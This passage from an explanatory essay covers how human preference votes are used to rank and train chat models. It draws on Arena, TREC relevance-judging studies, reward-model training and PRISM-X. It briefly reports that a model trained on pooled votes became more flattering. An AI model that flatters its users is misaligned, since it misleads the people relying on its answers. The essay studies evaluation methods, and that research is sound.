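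To study arbitrary votes, Zhao's team recruited four committed computer science students, gave them unlimited time, and asked them to judge answers to broad questions such as how to improve the education system. Even when the students scored reasoning, organization and other qualities separately, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was below 0.12 in 17 of 20 comparisons. These careful raters disagreed almost as much as careless ones would have. Discarding votes that others disagree with therefore removes arbitrary votes as well as careless ones, although the arbitrary votes are useful evidence that two models are about equally good.

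Arena has some quality control, although Surge claims it has none. Zhao and colleagues list several measures, including bot detection, a daily limit on votes from one network address, and a search for abnormal voting patterns. But these mainly catch bots, and they miss some. In October 2024, Zhao's team used a script to get past the checks and cast votes, choosing "tie" each time to avoid distorting the rankings.

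The search for abnormal patterns compares each person's votes with other people's votes on the same pairs of models. Chiang's team tested it on 25 people who had typed nonsense or the same word over and over, and on 25 normal users. The stricter setting flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. Someone who types normal prompts but votes without reading the answers would be harder to catch.

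Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate how reliable each person's clicks are without checking any of the answers. They have in mind the comparison mode in ChatGPT, which sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Their idea is to take the two answers from different models, A and B, one of which is clearly stronger. Careful users should pick the stronger model more often, while people who click at random will pick each about half the time. Cai and Li write this as

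$$P(\text{user picks A}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *μ* is the share of comparisons that A wins in the whole population when people judge properly, and *η* is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If A deserves to win 80% of the time, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 will pick it 65% of the time.

The company can't observe attentiveness, so it has to estimate each user's and the whole group's at the same time. Cai and Li do this with expectation-maximization, a standard method that alternates between the two estimates. In a simplified example, two users, Ann and Ben, are each either fully attentive or clicking at random. An attentive user would pick answer A 80% of the time. Ann picked it in 16 of her 20 votes and Ben in 12 of his 20.

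1. Start with a guess about the group, for example that half of all users are attentive.
2. For each user, compare how probable their votes would be from an attentive person and from a random clicker. Ann's votes are (0.8/0.5)¹⁶ × (0.2/0.5)⁴, or about 47, times more probable from an attentive person. For Ben the figure is 0.18. Starting from even odds, this gives Ann a 98% chance of being attentive and Ben a 16% chance.
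3. Update the guess about the group by averaging these chances, which gives 57%.
4. Repeat the last two steps with the new guess until the numbers stop changing. They settle at about 60% for the group, 99% for Ann and 22% for Ben.
5. Keep the votes of users who are at least 95% likely to be attentive enough. Ann's votes stay and Ben's go.

The full method also estimates how attentive each type of user is, and can let attentiveness vary continuously from person to person.

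The votes alone aren't enough to determine how attentive users are, however. Suppose users pick A 60% of the time. They may be fully attentive, with A deserving to win 60% of the time, or A may deserve to win every time and users may have an attentiveness of only 0.2. Both produce the same votes, because 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 and 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 both equal 0.6. To tell these cases apart, Cai and Li use outside information about how good A is, such as judgments by engineers or language experts on a few dozen comparisons. With 50 comparisons and a true win rate of 80%, the estimated win rate would typically be within about 11 points of the true one. The method therefore relies on outside raters to establish how an attentive author would vote.

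Cai and Li tested the filter on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each. A reward model supplied the attentive users' votes, and the other users voted at random. Training a chat model only on the votes of the 80% of users the method estimated to be most attentive raised its win rate against its untrained version by 1 to 6 points in four tests. When both answers came from the same model, filtering brought no improvement, because nothing distinguished attentive users from random ones. The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, so the test favoured the method.

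Cai and Li assume that each user's prompts resemble everyone else's, but real users' prompts may not. Ben could be a careful person who mostly asks for short, friendly messages, which both models write equally well. He would then pick A about as often as B even while paying full attention. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or prompts by topic in such cases. That might solve the problem for Ben, but not for someone whose reasons for choosing an answer never appear in the prompt. The filter measures how closely a person's choices follow the majority's, and people can differ from the majority for reasons other than carelessness.

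### Telling an error from a private reason

Relabelling can't show whether an author disagrees with an outside rater because of a mistake or because of private context. Dana picked the warm draft once because her friend already had the official notice, and another time because she had the notice period wrong. The prompt, the drafts and her vote could be identical in both cases, and a careful outsider would choose the formal draft each time. A relabelling study would record the same disagreement twice, although her choice was right only the first time.

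To tell the cases apart, researchers need to change what each judge knows and see who changes their mind. They could do it like this:

1. Before showing the answers, ask the author what the request is for and what an outsider should know. Then collect the author's vote.
2. Have an outsider check the facts in both answers and vote, seeing only the prompt.
3. When they disagree, give the outsider the author's note and ask for a new vote.
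4. Give the author the outsider's list of factual errors and ask for a new vote.
5. Do steps 3 and 4 for only a random half of the disagreements. In the other half, ask both people to vote again without telling them anything new.

A test of whether fact-checking corrects authors' ratings needs a comparison group because people change their minds anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants contradicted about a third of their earlier choices without learning anything new. Without a comparison group, all such changes would look like errors that the fact-check had corrected.

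In an invented example, researchers collect 800 votes and outside raters disagree with 200 of them, or 25%. The outside raters give new information in 100 of those cases.

| Who changed their vote | With new information (100 cases) | Without it (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outsider | 40 | 15 |
| Only the author | 25 | 20 |
| Both | 15 | 5 |
| Neither | 20 | 60 |

In 100 disagreements, 55 outsiders changed their vote after reading the author's notes, compared with 20 without them, so the notes changed the verdict in about 35. Among authors, 40 changed their vote after reading a fact-check and 25 changed without one, so the fact-check accounts for about 15 changes. Without the 25 for comparison, a reader might conclude that authors had been wrong in 40 cases. By these estimates, private context would explain more than twice as many of the disagreements as factual errors.

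The margin of error is about 13 points for both effects, so the true effect of the notes could be from about 22 to 48 points, and that of the fact-checks from about 2 to 28. A team that wants to measure author error precisely therefore needs more than 200 disagreements. At four minutes per vote, checking the original 800 would already take the outsiders about 53 hours.

When both people change their vote, they swap sides and still disagree. For example, Dana might learn about the notice period and switch to the formal draft, while the outsider learns that Dana's landlord is a friend and switches to the warm one. The solution is to give both of them all the information and ask them to vote a third time. Dana might then remember that her landlord has agreed in writing to a shorter notice period, and go back to the warm draft. In that case the fact-check was correct but didn't give her a reason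 to change her vote.

If neither rater changes their vote, the disagreement is probably about taste or how much a known fault matters. The author's vote should usually stand, since the answer was for them.

An author's note to an outside rater should describe the situation rather than the kind of answer the author wanted. "I wanted something warm and short" gives away which draft to pick, while "He's an old friend and I've already sent the official notice" lets the outsider judge which draft fits. Asking for the note before the author sees the answers also stops authors from inventing a reason for a vote they have already cast.

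The fact-check should name the particular error, because a general warning may have little effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them. An author told only that AI answers may contain errors might lower a rating and still send the draft. It is worth asking authors which answer they would now use, as well as which they prefer.

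Researchers should also run the test on some of the votes where the author and the outsider agreed, with a second person checking the facts, because both judges may have missed the same mistake. Suppose that fact-checks of these votes change the minds of 5 more authors in 100 than simply asking again does, compared with 15 in 100 among the disagreements. With 600 agreements and 200 disagreements, each group would contain about 30 errors, so a study that relabelled only the disagreements would miss half of the errors.

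## Whether the choice of judge changes which model wins

The person who wrote a prompt and an outside rater can disagree about many individual answers and still agree about which model is better. Suppose each prefers model A on 60 of 100 prompts. They could give the same verdict on as few as 20, and both would still pick A as the winner. Switching judges changes the winner only when their disagreements favour one model enough to cancel the other's lead.

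Search researchers have worried since the 1950s that the choice of judge could affect test results. Saracevic's *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (2008) describes how two teams tried to compare their indexing systems on 98 requests but disagreed about which documents answered them. They agreed on only 31% even after each team had reconsidered the other's choices, and they ended the test. Search tests since then have mostly used one judge per request, so it matters whether a different judge would have changed the result.

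### Search systems ranked by different judges

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, studied whether the choice of judge changes which search system wins at TREC, the search evaluations run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The person who writes a TREC topic also marks which documents are relevant to it. For each of 49 topics, two other assessors judged up to 200 documents that the topic's author had marked relevant and 200 that the author had rejected.

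Researchers usually measure this kind of agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both judges call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. If two judges each mark 100 documents as relevant and agree on 60, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The two assessors' overlaps with the topic author were 42% and 49%. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) estimates that these overlaps would have been about 30% and 35% if the assessors had judged every document the author did.

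Voorhees then ranked 33 search systems many times, each time picking one of the three assessors at random for each topic. She compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The mean rank correlation was 0.938, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. The 33 systems make 528 pairs, and two rankings typically disagreed on the order of only about 16. A second experiment, with 74 systems and judges from the University of Waterloo, also found low overlap between judges and stable rankings.

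Averaging over many topics explains much of this stability. Saracevic points out that rankings on individual topics varied considerably with the judge. Rankings in a leaderboard's narrow categories may therefore depend more on the judge, since each category averages over fewer prompts.

The other assessors in Voorhees's first experiment did the same job as the topic authors. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared judges who differed more. "Gold" judges wrote the topics and were experts in the task, "silver" judges were experts who hadn't written the topics, and "bronze" judges were neither. The three groups often disagreed about which documents were relevant, but gold and silver judges ranked the systems almost identically, with a tau of 0.96 or 0.94 depending on the scoring method. The tau between gold and bronze judges was only 0.73 or 0.66, according to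 *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016).

Replacing the author with a novice changed the order of 14% to 17% of pairs, compared with 2% or 3% for another expert. Whether novices can stand in for the other judges seems to have been a close call. One version of the paper's abstract concludes that these "bronze" judges may not be able to, while the version that NIST lists under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008) concludes that they may, "with some caution". An expert in a work task probably knows roughly what a colleague needs from a search, unlike a stranger judging a personal message.

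Palotti's team found one way outside raters can change how systems rank. They used health queries that people had written after seeing images or videos of a condition such as ringworm. Paid medical students judged whether a page helped with the condition behind the query. Unpaid medical students, who worked in class under time pressure and without training, tended to judge whether the page matched the query itself. On one of three scoring methods, the two groups' rankings of 42 systems agreed with a tau of 0.64, barely above the 0.60 the researchers got from random labels.

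The rankings barely changed when one paid student's labels replaced another's (tau of 0.90 to 0.96). But only 13 of the 66 queries had a second paid judge, so most of the labels stayed the same.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's test on 43 Bing queries that came with no description of what the searcher wanted. Eight academics rejudged the documents and wrote down what they imagined the searcher needed. For a query about speech disorders caused by cerebral palsy, one pictured a patient's worried sibling and another a reader with medical knowledge. Agreement was very low, yet the systems again ranked in a similar order. However, some newer systems built on large language models, or that had learned from them, dropped in the ranking under the new judgments. Parry's team suspects that developers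 had gradually fitted such systems to the original judges' opinions.

| Judges compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| TREC assessors, including topic authors (Voorhees) | 0.94 | 3% |
| Topic authors and other experts (Bailey and colleagues) | 0.94–0.96 | 2–3% |
| Topic authors and novices (Bailey and colleagues) | 0.66–0.73 | 14–17% |
| Paid and unpaid medical students (Palotti and colleagues) | 0.64–0.81 | 10–18% |
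| Original assessors and eight academics (Parry and colleagues) | 0.88–0.90 | 5–6% |

TREC's topic writers wrote their topics for the test, much as paid participants write prompts on request. Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, instead asked 20 people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, for search tasks they had just done or were about to do. For 16 of these tasks, the searcher and five outsiders judged the same 15 web pages. Outsiders agreed with the searcher 79% of the time overall, 84% on tasks with a definite answer and 75% on open-ended ones. The overlap was 61%, higher than in Voorhees's experiments.

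One likely reason is that the outsiders could read each searcher's description of their situation and what would count as relevant, which averaged about 86 words. A majority vote of the five outsiders also matched the searcher 79% of the time, so using more raters didn't improve agreement. Wakeling's team didn't rank any search systems, so the study shows only that outsiders with a good description can come fairly close to the searcher's judgments of single pages.

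People who write a search topic can also misjudge its results. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023), Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote the topics for a search evaluation and judged the results themselves. When they later rechecked documents that they had rejected but outsiders had called relevant, they changed their minds about almost half. They concluded that outsiders' motivation and training may matter more than whether the judge wrote the topic.

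### Chat models ranked by users and experts

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) compared model rankings from Arena users and outside raters on questions that include an image. Four PhD students judged 516 battles, and the team calculated Bradley-Terry scores from their verdicts and from users' votes. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87.

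On 100 battles that three of the students judged, users agreed with the students 72% of the time and the students agreed with one another 77% of the time, excluding ties. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. A user's vote therefore predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's vote did.

The 0.88 correlation may understate how closely the users' and students' rankings match. With 17 models and 516 battles, each model appeared in about 60 on average, so its win rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That noise would keep the correlation below 1 even if users and students had identical tastes.

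But the models ranged from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to much weaker open ones, and most sensible judges would put those in roughly the right order. A high correlation across such a range is weak evidence that users and experts would choose the same winner from the top three. The students also voted for the answers they preferred, so they may have shared the users' tastes. Chou's team found that length strongly influenced users' votes, especially for image captions, and attributed much of the open model InternVL2's high ranking to its style. If the students liked long answers too, both rankings would have overrated InternVL2.

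### Why random mistakes leave the order alone

Suppose model A gives the better answer on a share *w* of prompts, and voters pick the worse answer on a share *e* of them, whichever model wrote it. A gets a vote when it is better and the voter is right, or when it is worse and the voter is wrong:

$$w_{\text{observed}} = w(1-e) + (1-w)e = w - e(2w-1)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives Cai and Li's formula again, with 1 − 2*e* in place of attentiveness:

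$$w_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random mistakes at rate *e* multiply a model's lead by 1 − 2*e*, which shrinks the lead but can't reverse it unless voters are wrong more than half the time.

In the Arena relabelling study, GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama 2 in 81% of users' votes and about 88% of experts' votes, so it wins easily with either judge. If the experts were right, the users' error rate *e* is (0.88 − 0.81) / (2 × 0.88 − 1), or about 9%. But users and experts disagreed in 22% to 27% of those battles, so many of the disagreements must have cancelled out. In roughly 18% of the battles, users chose Llama 2 and the first expert chose GPT-4 Turbo, and in 9% the reverse happened.

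Random mistakes do increase the number of votes needed to find the winner. If model A is better on 52% of prompts, the sample-size rule from the search experiments requires about 2,400 error-free votes to show a statistically significant lead, or about 3,600 votes if 9% of them are wrong.

Rating mistakes can also distort a leaderboard if some models have faced much weaker opponents than others. With 9% errors, a model that should beat an opponent 99% of the time wins only 90%. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a gap of 2.2 points instead of 4.6, so a strong model that has faced mostly weak ones can look worse than it is. This problem disappears if every pair of models meets equally often, because the formula ranks models by their total wins, and random mistakes move every total toward half of the model's matches by the same factor.

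All of this assumes that voters are equally likely to make a mistake whichever model wrote the better answer. Suppose A is better on 55% of prompts, but B sounds more confident. If voters wrongly choose B on 20% of the prompts where A is better, and wrongly choose A on 5% of those where B is better, A's share of the votes is 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 46%, so B wins the vote even though A is better on more prompts.

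### When outsiders choose a different winner

The winner can change even if nobody makes a mistake, because a prompt's author may know things an outside rater doesn't. In this invented example, outsiders prefer model A, which writes longer answers, on 60% of prompts. On a quarter of the prompts, the authors wanted a short answer but didn't say so.

| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Outsiders choose A | Authors choose A |
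|---|---|---|---|
| Author wanted a short answer | 25% | 60% | 10% |
| All others | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 60% | 47.5% |

Model A wins comfortably when outsiders judge but loses when the people who wrote the prompts do. The winner would change whenever more than a fifth of the authors wanted short answers, because A drops half a point for each 1% of prompts whose authors want them.

The agreement rate would do little to reveal the change of winner. Outsiders and authors must disagree on at least half of the brevity prompts, or 12.5% of all prompts, but they could agree on the rest. Their agreement rate could therefore be as high as 87.5%, which would count as excellent in most relabelling studies. If authors had instead disagreed with outsiders on a random 12.5% of prompts, A would still have won, with 57.5%.

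Researchers can tell these situations apart by counting the disagreements in each direction. In the example, outsiders chose A and authors chose B on 125 of every 1,000 prompts, and the reverse never happened. Random departures would produce 75 disagreements of the first kind and 50 of the second, a net shift of 25 towards B. A starts with 600 wins from outsiders, so it loses its majority if the net shift exceeds 100. A net shift of 125 would change the winner, but 25 would not. Estimating the net shift from a small relabelled sample would give a rough figure, but one much more useful than an agreement rate.

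If outside raters favor the wrong model, collecting more of their ratings would only make researchers more confident in the wrong winner. Something similar may have happened when Chouldechova and Mease compared two versions of Google's algorithm. Outsiders' ratings were negative, while ratings from the people who wrote the queries were neutral.

### How few votes decide first place

When two models are nearly tied, a very small shift in votes is enough to change which one wins. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model came first. Because there are far too many possible sets to try them all, their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates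 the scores to confirm that the order has changed.

*Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT News) reports that removing two of more than 57,000 votes, or 0.0035%, was enough to change which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. On MT-bench, where experts judge answers to carefully written prompts, changing the top model required removing 83 of 2,575 votes, or about 3%.

Huang's team thinks that MT-bench is probably sturdier because of its expert judges and careful prompts. That may be part of the explanation, but the two collections also cover different models, and the team found that a ranking's sensitivity depends on how far apart the scores are. If two models are almost level, a few votes will decide between them, whoever the voters are. The team also found that rankings based on crowds of people were, overall, no more or less fragile than rankings based on AI judges.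 An experiment could isolate the effect of the judges by having prompt writers and experts vote on the same battles, then comparing how many votes it takes to change each ranking.

The test also looks for the votes whose removal would change the result most, since removing two votes at random would very rarely change anything. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the most influential votes tend to be upsets. A loss lowers a model's score in proportion to the chance of winning that the formula had given it, so losing to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time lowers its score almost twice as much as losing to an equal.

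A weak model can beat a strong one because the voter clicked carelessly or had reasons that outsiders can't see. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that in some of the influential votes, the user had rejected an answer that seemed clearly better, but that nobody can know what was in the user's mind. If a weak model had written Dana's warm draft, her vote would have looked like one of these mistakes. The researchers suggest asking voters how confident they are, which would help identify careless clicks but wouldn't flag Dana's vote, because she would have been very confident.

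Anyone reading a leaderboard should treat a lead this thin as a tie, as Arena's shared ranks already do to some extent.

### Training a reward model on the same labels

A leaderboard needs only one score for each chat model, so judges' disagreements on individual prompts can cancel out. A reward model has to score individual answers, so it can learn the wrong preferences from a judge's ratings even when those ratings rank the chat models correctly.

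Suppose a developer compares long and short answers, and outside raters prefer the long one 60% of the time on every kind of prompt. The people who wrote the prompts prefer the long answer on 90% of requests for work reports and 30% of requests for personal messages. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the prompt writers also prefer long answers 60% of the time overall, so both groups' votes would produce the same leaderboard. But a reward model trained on the prompt writers' votes can learn to score long reports about 2.2 points higher than short ones, and short messages about 0.8 points higher than long ones. One trained on the outside raters' votes will score long answers 0.4 points higher for both reports and messages.

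The authors' votes help only if the prompts show which kind of answer is wanted, and Dana's doesn't.

Random mistakes are less harmful because they rarely change which answer should score higher. If voters should prefer an answer 88% of the time but mistakes reduce this to 81%, the gap between the two answers' scores falls from about 2.0 to 1.45. This weakens the push toward the better answer relative to the penalty for straying from the original chat model, but a developer can offset this by reducing the penalty.

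A bias that raters share does more damage in training than on a leaderboard. If raters slightly favour long answers, a wordy model gains a few points in the rankings, but a chat model trained on their ratings may give longer and longer answers until the penalty outweighs the gain.

The evidence from search is mixed. NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests*, a slide on the TREC results, leaves open how the choice of judge would affect systems that learn from judgments. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* suggests that the judge may matter more for systems that rely heavily on people, including to train classifiers. In a TREC task on legal documents, correcting assessors' errors changed the systems' relative scores a great deal. But according to Wakeling and colleagues, Webber and Pickens found that training a text classifier on outsiders' judgments made it less accurate, with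 little practical effect on how it ranked results.

Document classifiers are only a rough guide to reward models, which are used to train another model. A direct test would collect votes from prompt authors and outsiders on the same pairs of answers, train one reward model on each set of votes, and use each reward model to train a separate copy of the same chat model. New authors would then compare the two chat models' answers to their own prompts, ideally prompts they had a real use for.

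## Reusing ratings after their authors have gone

Teams that collect votes from prompt authors usually hope to use them for years. The trouble starts when somebody releases a new model.

### Adding a model the authors never saw

Suppose a team asks 1,000 prompt authors to compare answers from models A and B, and 60% prefer A. A year later, the team wants to test model C but can no longer reach the authors. It runs the old prompts through C and hires outside raters to compare C's answers with B's, and 65% of them prefer C. The team puts all the votes into one Bradley-Terry calculation, which places A 0.41 points above B and C 0.62 points above B. C therefore looks like the best model, with a 55% chance of being preferred to A.

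However, the raters never compared A with B. Perhaps 70% of them would have chosen A, because it writes the formal answers that suit a typical asker. That would put A 0.85 points above B, and A would beat C 56% of the time. The team would then have mistaken the effect of changing judges for an improvement in the model.

To avoid this, the same judges have to make all the comparisons. If outsiders also vote on A against C, the team learns which of the two they prefer. Their votes on A against B show how much they differ from the authors, who judged the same pair. At four minutes a vote, 1,000 votes on each of these two pairs would take about 133 hours. The team still won't know whether the authors would have preferred C.

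Search researchers deal with a milder version of this problem. For each topic, human judges read a "pool" of the top results from many search systems, and researchers treat every other document as irrelevant. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) defines a collection as reusable if it is fair even to systems that didn't contribute to the pool. A new system that finds good documents nobody has judged gets no credit for them. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) points out that this can lead researchers to abandon a promising idea too early, though the gaps matter less when they affect the systems being compared equally.

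Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested a 1999 collection of 50 topics and about 525,000 documents. They ran five newer searches on it, three of which used neural networks, and pooled the results with 52 sets of results from 1999 that had not contributed to the original pool. The new pool contained 3,842 documents that nobody had judged. New assessors found only 158 of them relevant, about 4%. Adding these judgments left the ranking of 134 sets of results almost unchanged, with a Kendall's tau above 0.99.

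The original assessors weren't available, and the researchers said that after more than 20 years, those people would have been essentially different assessors anyway. The new assessors first read the old judgments on each topic to get a sense of how the original assessor had approached it.

The collection lasted partly because so much human work went into it. Its judges read 86,830 documents, and people helped run some of the searches. Another reason is that every system searches the same documents. A chat model writes its own answers, so nobody has judged any of model C's, and treating them all as bad would make no sense. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) measures reusability by counting a new system's unjudged results, or "holes", and by that measure chat answers are the worst case.

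Chat researchers can still copy the way the new assessors prepared. Before an outsider judges a third draft for Dana, a team can show the outsider her vote on the first two and any note she left. This adds perhaps a minute to each judgment. Voorhees and colleagues accepted that their old and new judgments might not be fully consistent but didn't expect this to affect the ranking of systems. Any inconsistency would matter more to someone who wants to know which draft Dana would choose.

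### Asking the authors back, or imitating them

Some prompt authors can be found again. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants about two years later to write new prompts and compare four unnamed models. This took each person 52 minutes on average at £12 an hour, or about £5,500 in total pay. The approach replaces the old prompts but keeps the people, whose earlier votes and profiles are already on file.

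The experiment also tested whether old votes can still train a model. One of the four models was trained on everybody's pooled 2023 votes. In 2025, the same people chose its first answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the model without that training. A version personalised to each participant did only slightly better. Much of the pooled model's advantage came from its longer answers, and the training also made it more flattering. Still, old votes seem to keep more of their value for training than for testing new models.

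An AI model can also stand in for the missing author. The team gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the four models as that person would. It picked their favourite 40% of the time when it read their real conversations and 32% when it held the conversations itself, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants weren't always consistent either. The model they ranked first was the one they had rated highest in 68.8% of cases, even though they gave both judgments in the same session.

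Taken together, the imitations did much better. Their overall scores for the four models correlated at 0.98 or higher with the participants' scores, although one version swapped the top two models. They also strongly favored whichever model was listed first. When GPT-4o held the conversations, it ranked the first model in the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, so anyone using this method should shuffle the order. This method looks like an inexpensive way to spot a clearly better model, but it doesn't seem good at filling in one author's missing vote. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model with more information about the person might do better.

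### One vote, three explanations

Even before a new model appears, a single vote per prompt is hard to interpret. We can write the strength of a judge's leaning toward one answer as

$$v = q + p + e$$

Here *q* is shared quality, or how a typical person who sends this prompt leans. The shift from the author's private context is *p*, and *e* is carelessness, such as a misreading or a stray click, which would come out differently another time. A vote records only whether the sum of the three is above or below zero.

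Suppose Dana picks the warm draft. The dataset stores the same label whatever her reason, but repeat votes would tell the reasons apart.

| Why Dana picked the warm draft | If Dana votes again | If five outsiders vote |
|---|---|---|
| It is the better draft for most people | Warm | Mostly warm |
| Her landlord is a friend | Warm | Mostly formal |
| She clicked without reading | Either | Mostly formal |

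Collecting more prompts with one vote each doesn't separate the three parts, because each vote mixes them in unknown proportions. Having the same author vote again reveals carelessness (*e*), which changes between votes while shared quality (*q*) and private context (*p*) stay the same. Votes from outsiders reveal shared quality, since outsiders don't know the author's context. If the author keeps preferring an answer that outsiders judge worse, the reason is probably private context.

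With slider scores, a team can estimate how large each part is. Suppose authors score pairs of answers twice, and outsiders score the same pairs. Across many pairs, the difference between an author's two scores in the first round has a correlation of 0.7 with the difference in the second round, and 0.4 with the difference in an outsider's scores. The author's two rounds share *q* and *p*, while the author and the outsider share only *q*. So about 40% of the variation is shared quality, 30% is private context and 30% is carelessness. The calculation assumes that the three parts are unrelated and that outsiders' scores vary as much as authors' do.

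The 0.4 has to be estimated by comparing outsiders' ratings with authors' ratings, because otherwise a wrong guess that outsiders share would make shared quality look larger than it is. One outsider per item is enough to estimate the average mixture across a dataset, but several are needed to tell which row of the table a particular vote belongs in.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how even a few repeat ratings can change how we interpret a result. Ten returning participants often changed their slight preferences, so the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where one answer had been rated "much better", which left 291 of 821 judgments. The model predicted 72.8% of these correctly, which the researchers describe as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated such choices.

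But a judge can match more than 73.9% of votes. If the inconsistency comes from random slips, a judge who knew each person's settled preference would match about 85%. The reward model therefore still had room to improve, though the 85% estimate is rough because it rests on 46 repeated choices.

Repeated ratings from outsiders are expensive. At two minutes per rating, having ten people rate each of the 2,582 most heavily rated prompts in Community Alignment takes about 860 hours, or between $24,000 and $77,000 at the project's pay rates. No user wrote those prompts, so the data has no author's vote to compare with the raters' votes and can't show how much private context matters.

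It's cheaper to repeat only a sample. In a dataset of 10,000 votes, 500 authors could vote again after a few days, and five outsiders could judge each of the same items. This adds 3,000 votes, or 30%. Authors who vote again the same afternoon may remember what they chose, while a year later Dana has moved out, and a different vote might reflect her new circumstances.

### When groups ask about different things

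Dataset builders often want to know whether older and younger people, or people in different countries, prefer different models. When everyone writes their own prompts, a difference in what people ask can look like a difference in taste. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more often about aliens, a subject GPT-4 might handle badly.

Suppose that men and women have identical tastes. In each group, 60% prefer model X's answers about recipes and 30% prefer its answers about aliens. If 90% of women's questions and 50% of men's are about recipes, and the rest are about aliens, X wins 57% of women's votes and 45% of men's. Someone looking only at these totals would conclude that women and men prefer different models, although they would vote the same way if they read the same answers.

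In PRISM, one small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Kirk's team gave each person's three types of conversation equal weight, but people still picked their own topics within each type. Participants also scored only 14 of the 21 models on average. So we can't tell how much of these differences comes from regional taste. Some may, since people who asked nearly identical questions also preferred different answers.

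An analyst can adjust for topic by giving each one the same weight in every group. If recipes and aliens each count for half, X gets 45% from both sexes and the apparent disagreement disappears. But if the data contain 1,000 women's votes, 100 votes about aliens determine half the women's result, and its margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 5. The analyst also needs to know each prompt's topic, and the PRISM software couldn't assign one to 30% of them.

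Alternatively, everyone can judge some of the same prompts, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, but none of the raters wrote those prompts. Chouldechova and Mease avoided this problem by having people judge both their own queries and other people's. With one owner and five outsiders, this takes six votes per prompt instead of one, but those votes also help separate shared quality from private context.

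### Standards that rise with the models

Votes also become harder to compare as people get used to better AI. In the 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 that Chen and colleagues studied, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

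The voters' relative preferences were much steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The evidence is weaker for 2023, when the stronger model's share fell during the first months, but 92% of the votes came from 2024. Changes in individual pairs could also cancel each other out in the average.

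Harder questions, changes to Arena's page and new voters don't fully explain the rise in rejections. The share of votes rejecting both answers still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. It also rose between Arena's 56 page changes, by 1.03 points a month in the strictest test. Among people casting their first vote, those who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers, but people who kept voting for at least a month also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month.

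By Chen's estimate, a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would beat a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end, so a team that looked only at rejections would have missed most of the progress in AI.

The researchers correct for this with reference models, meaning models that stay the same while people go on judging them. The method has three steps:

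1. Keep some pairs of unchanged models in the voting.
2. Each month, measure how much the rejection rate on these pairs has moved since the start.
3. Subtract that movement from the rejection rate of the model being studied.

For example, suppose voters reject the reference pairs 15% of the time in January and 22% in June, a rise of 7 points. Over the same months, rejections of a company's chat model rise from 18% to 26%. Subtracting the 7-point rise from the model's June figure leaves 19%, so the model's real change is about one point. Without the correction, the company might think an update had made the model much worse.

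Chen's team tested the method on 18 unchanged models, estimating the monthly movement for each one only from pairs that didn't include it. Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. The correction cut the average rise to 0.19 points a month, though three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

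The study can't show why people became harsher. They may have raised their standards or started reading more carefully, and either change would produce the same votes. The log has no prompt text, so the researchers could control only for tags such as language and difficulty. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether people have kept getting harsher at the same rate since.

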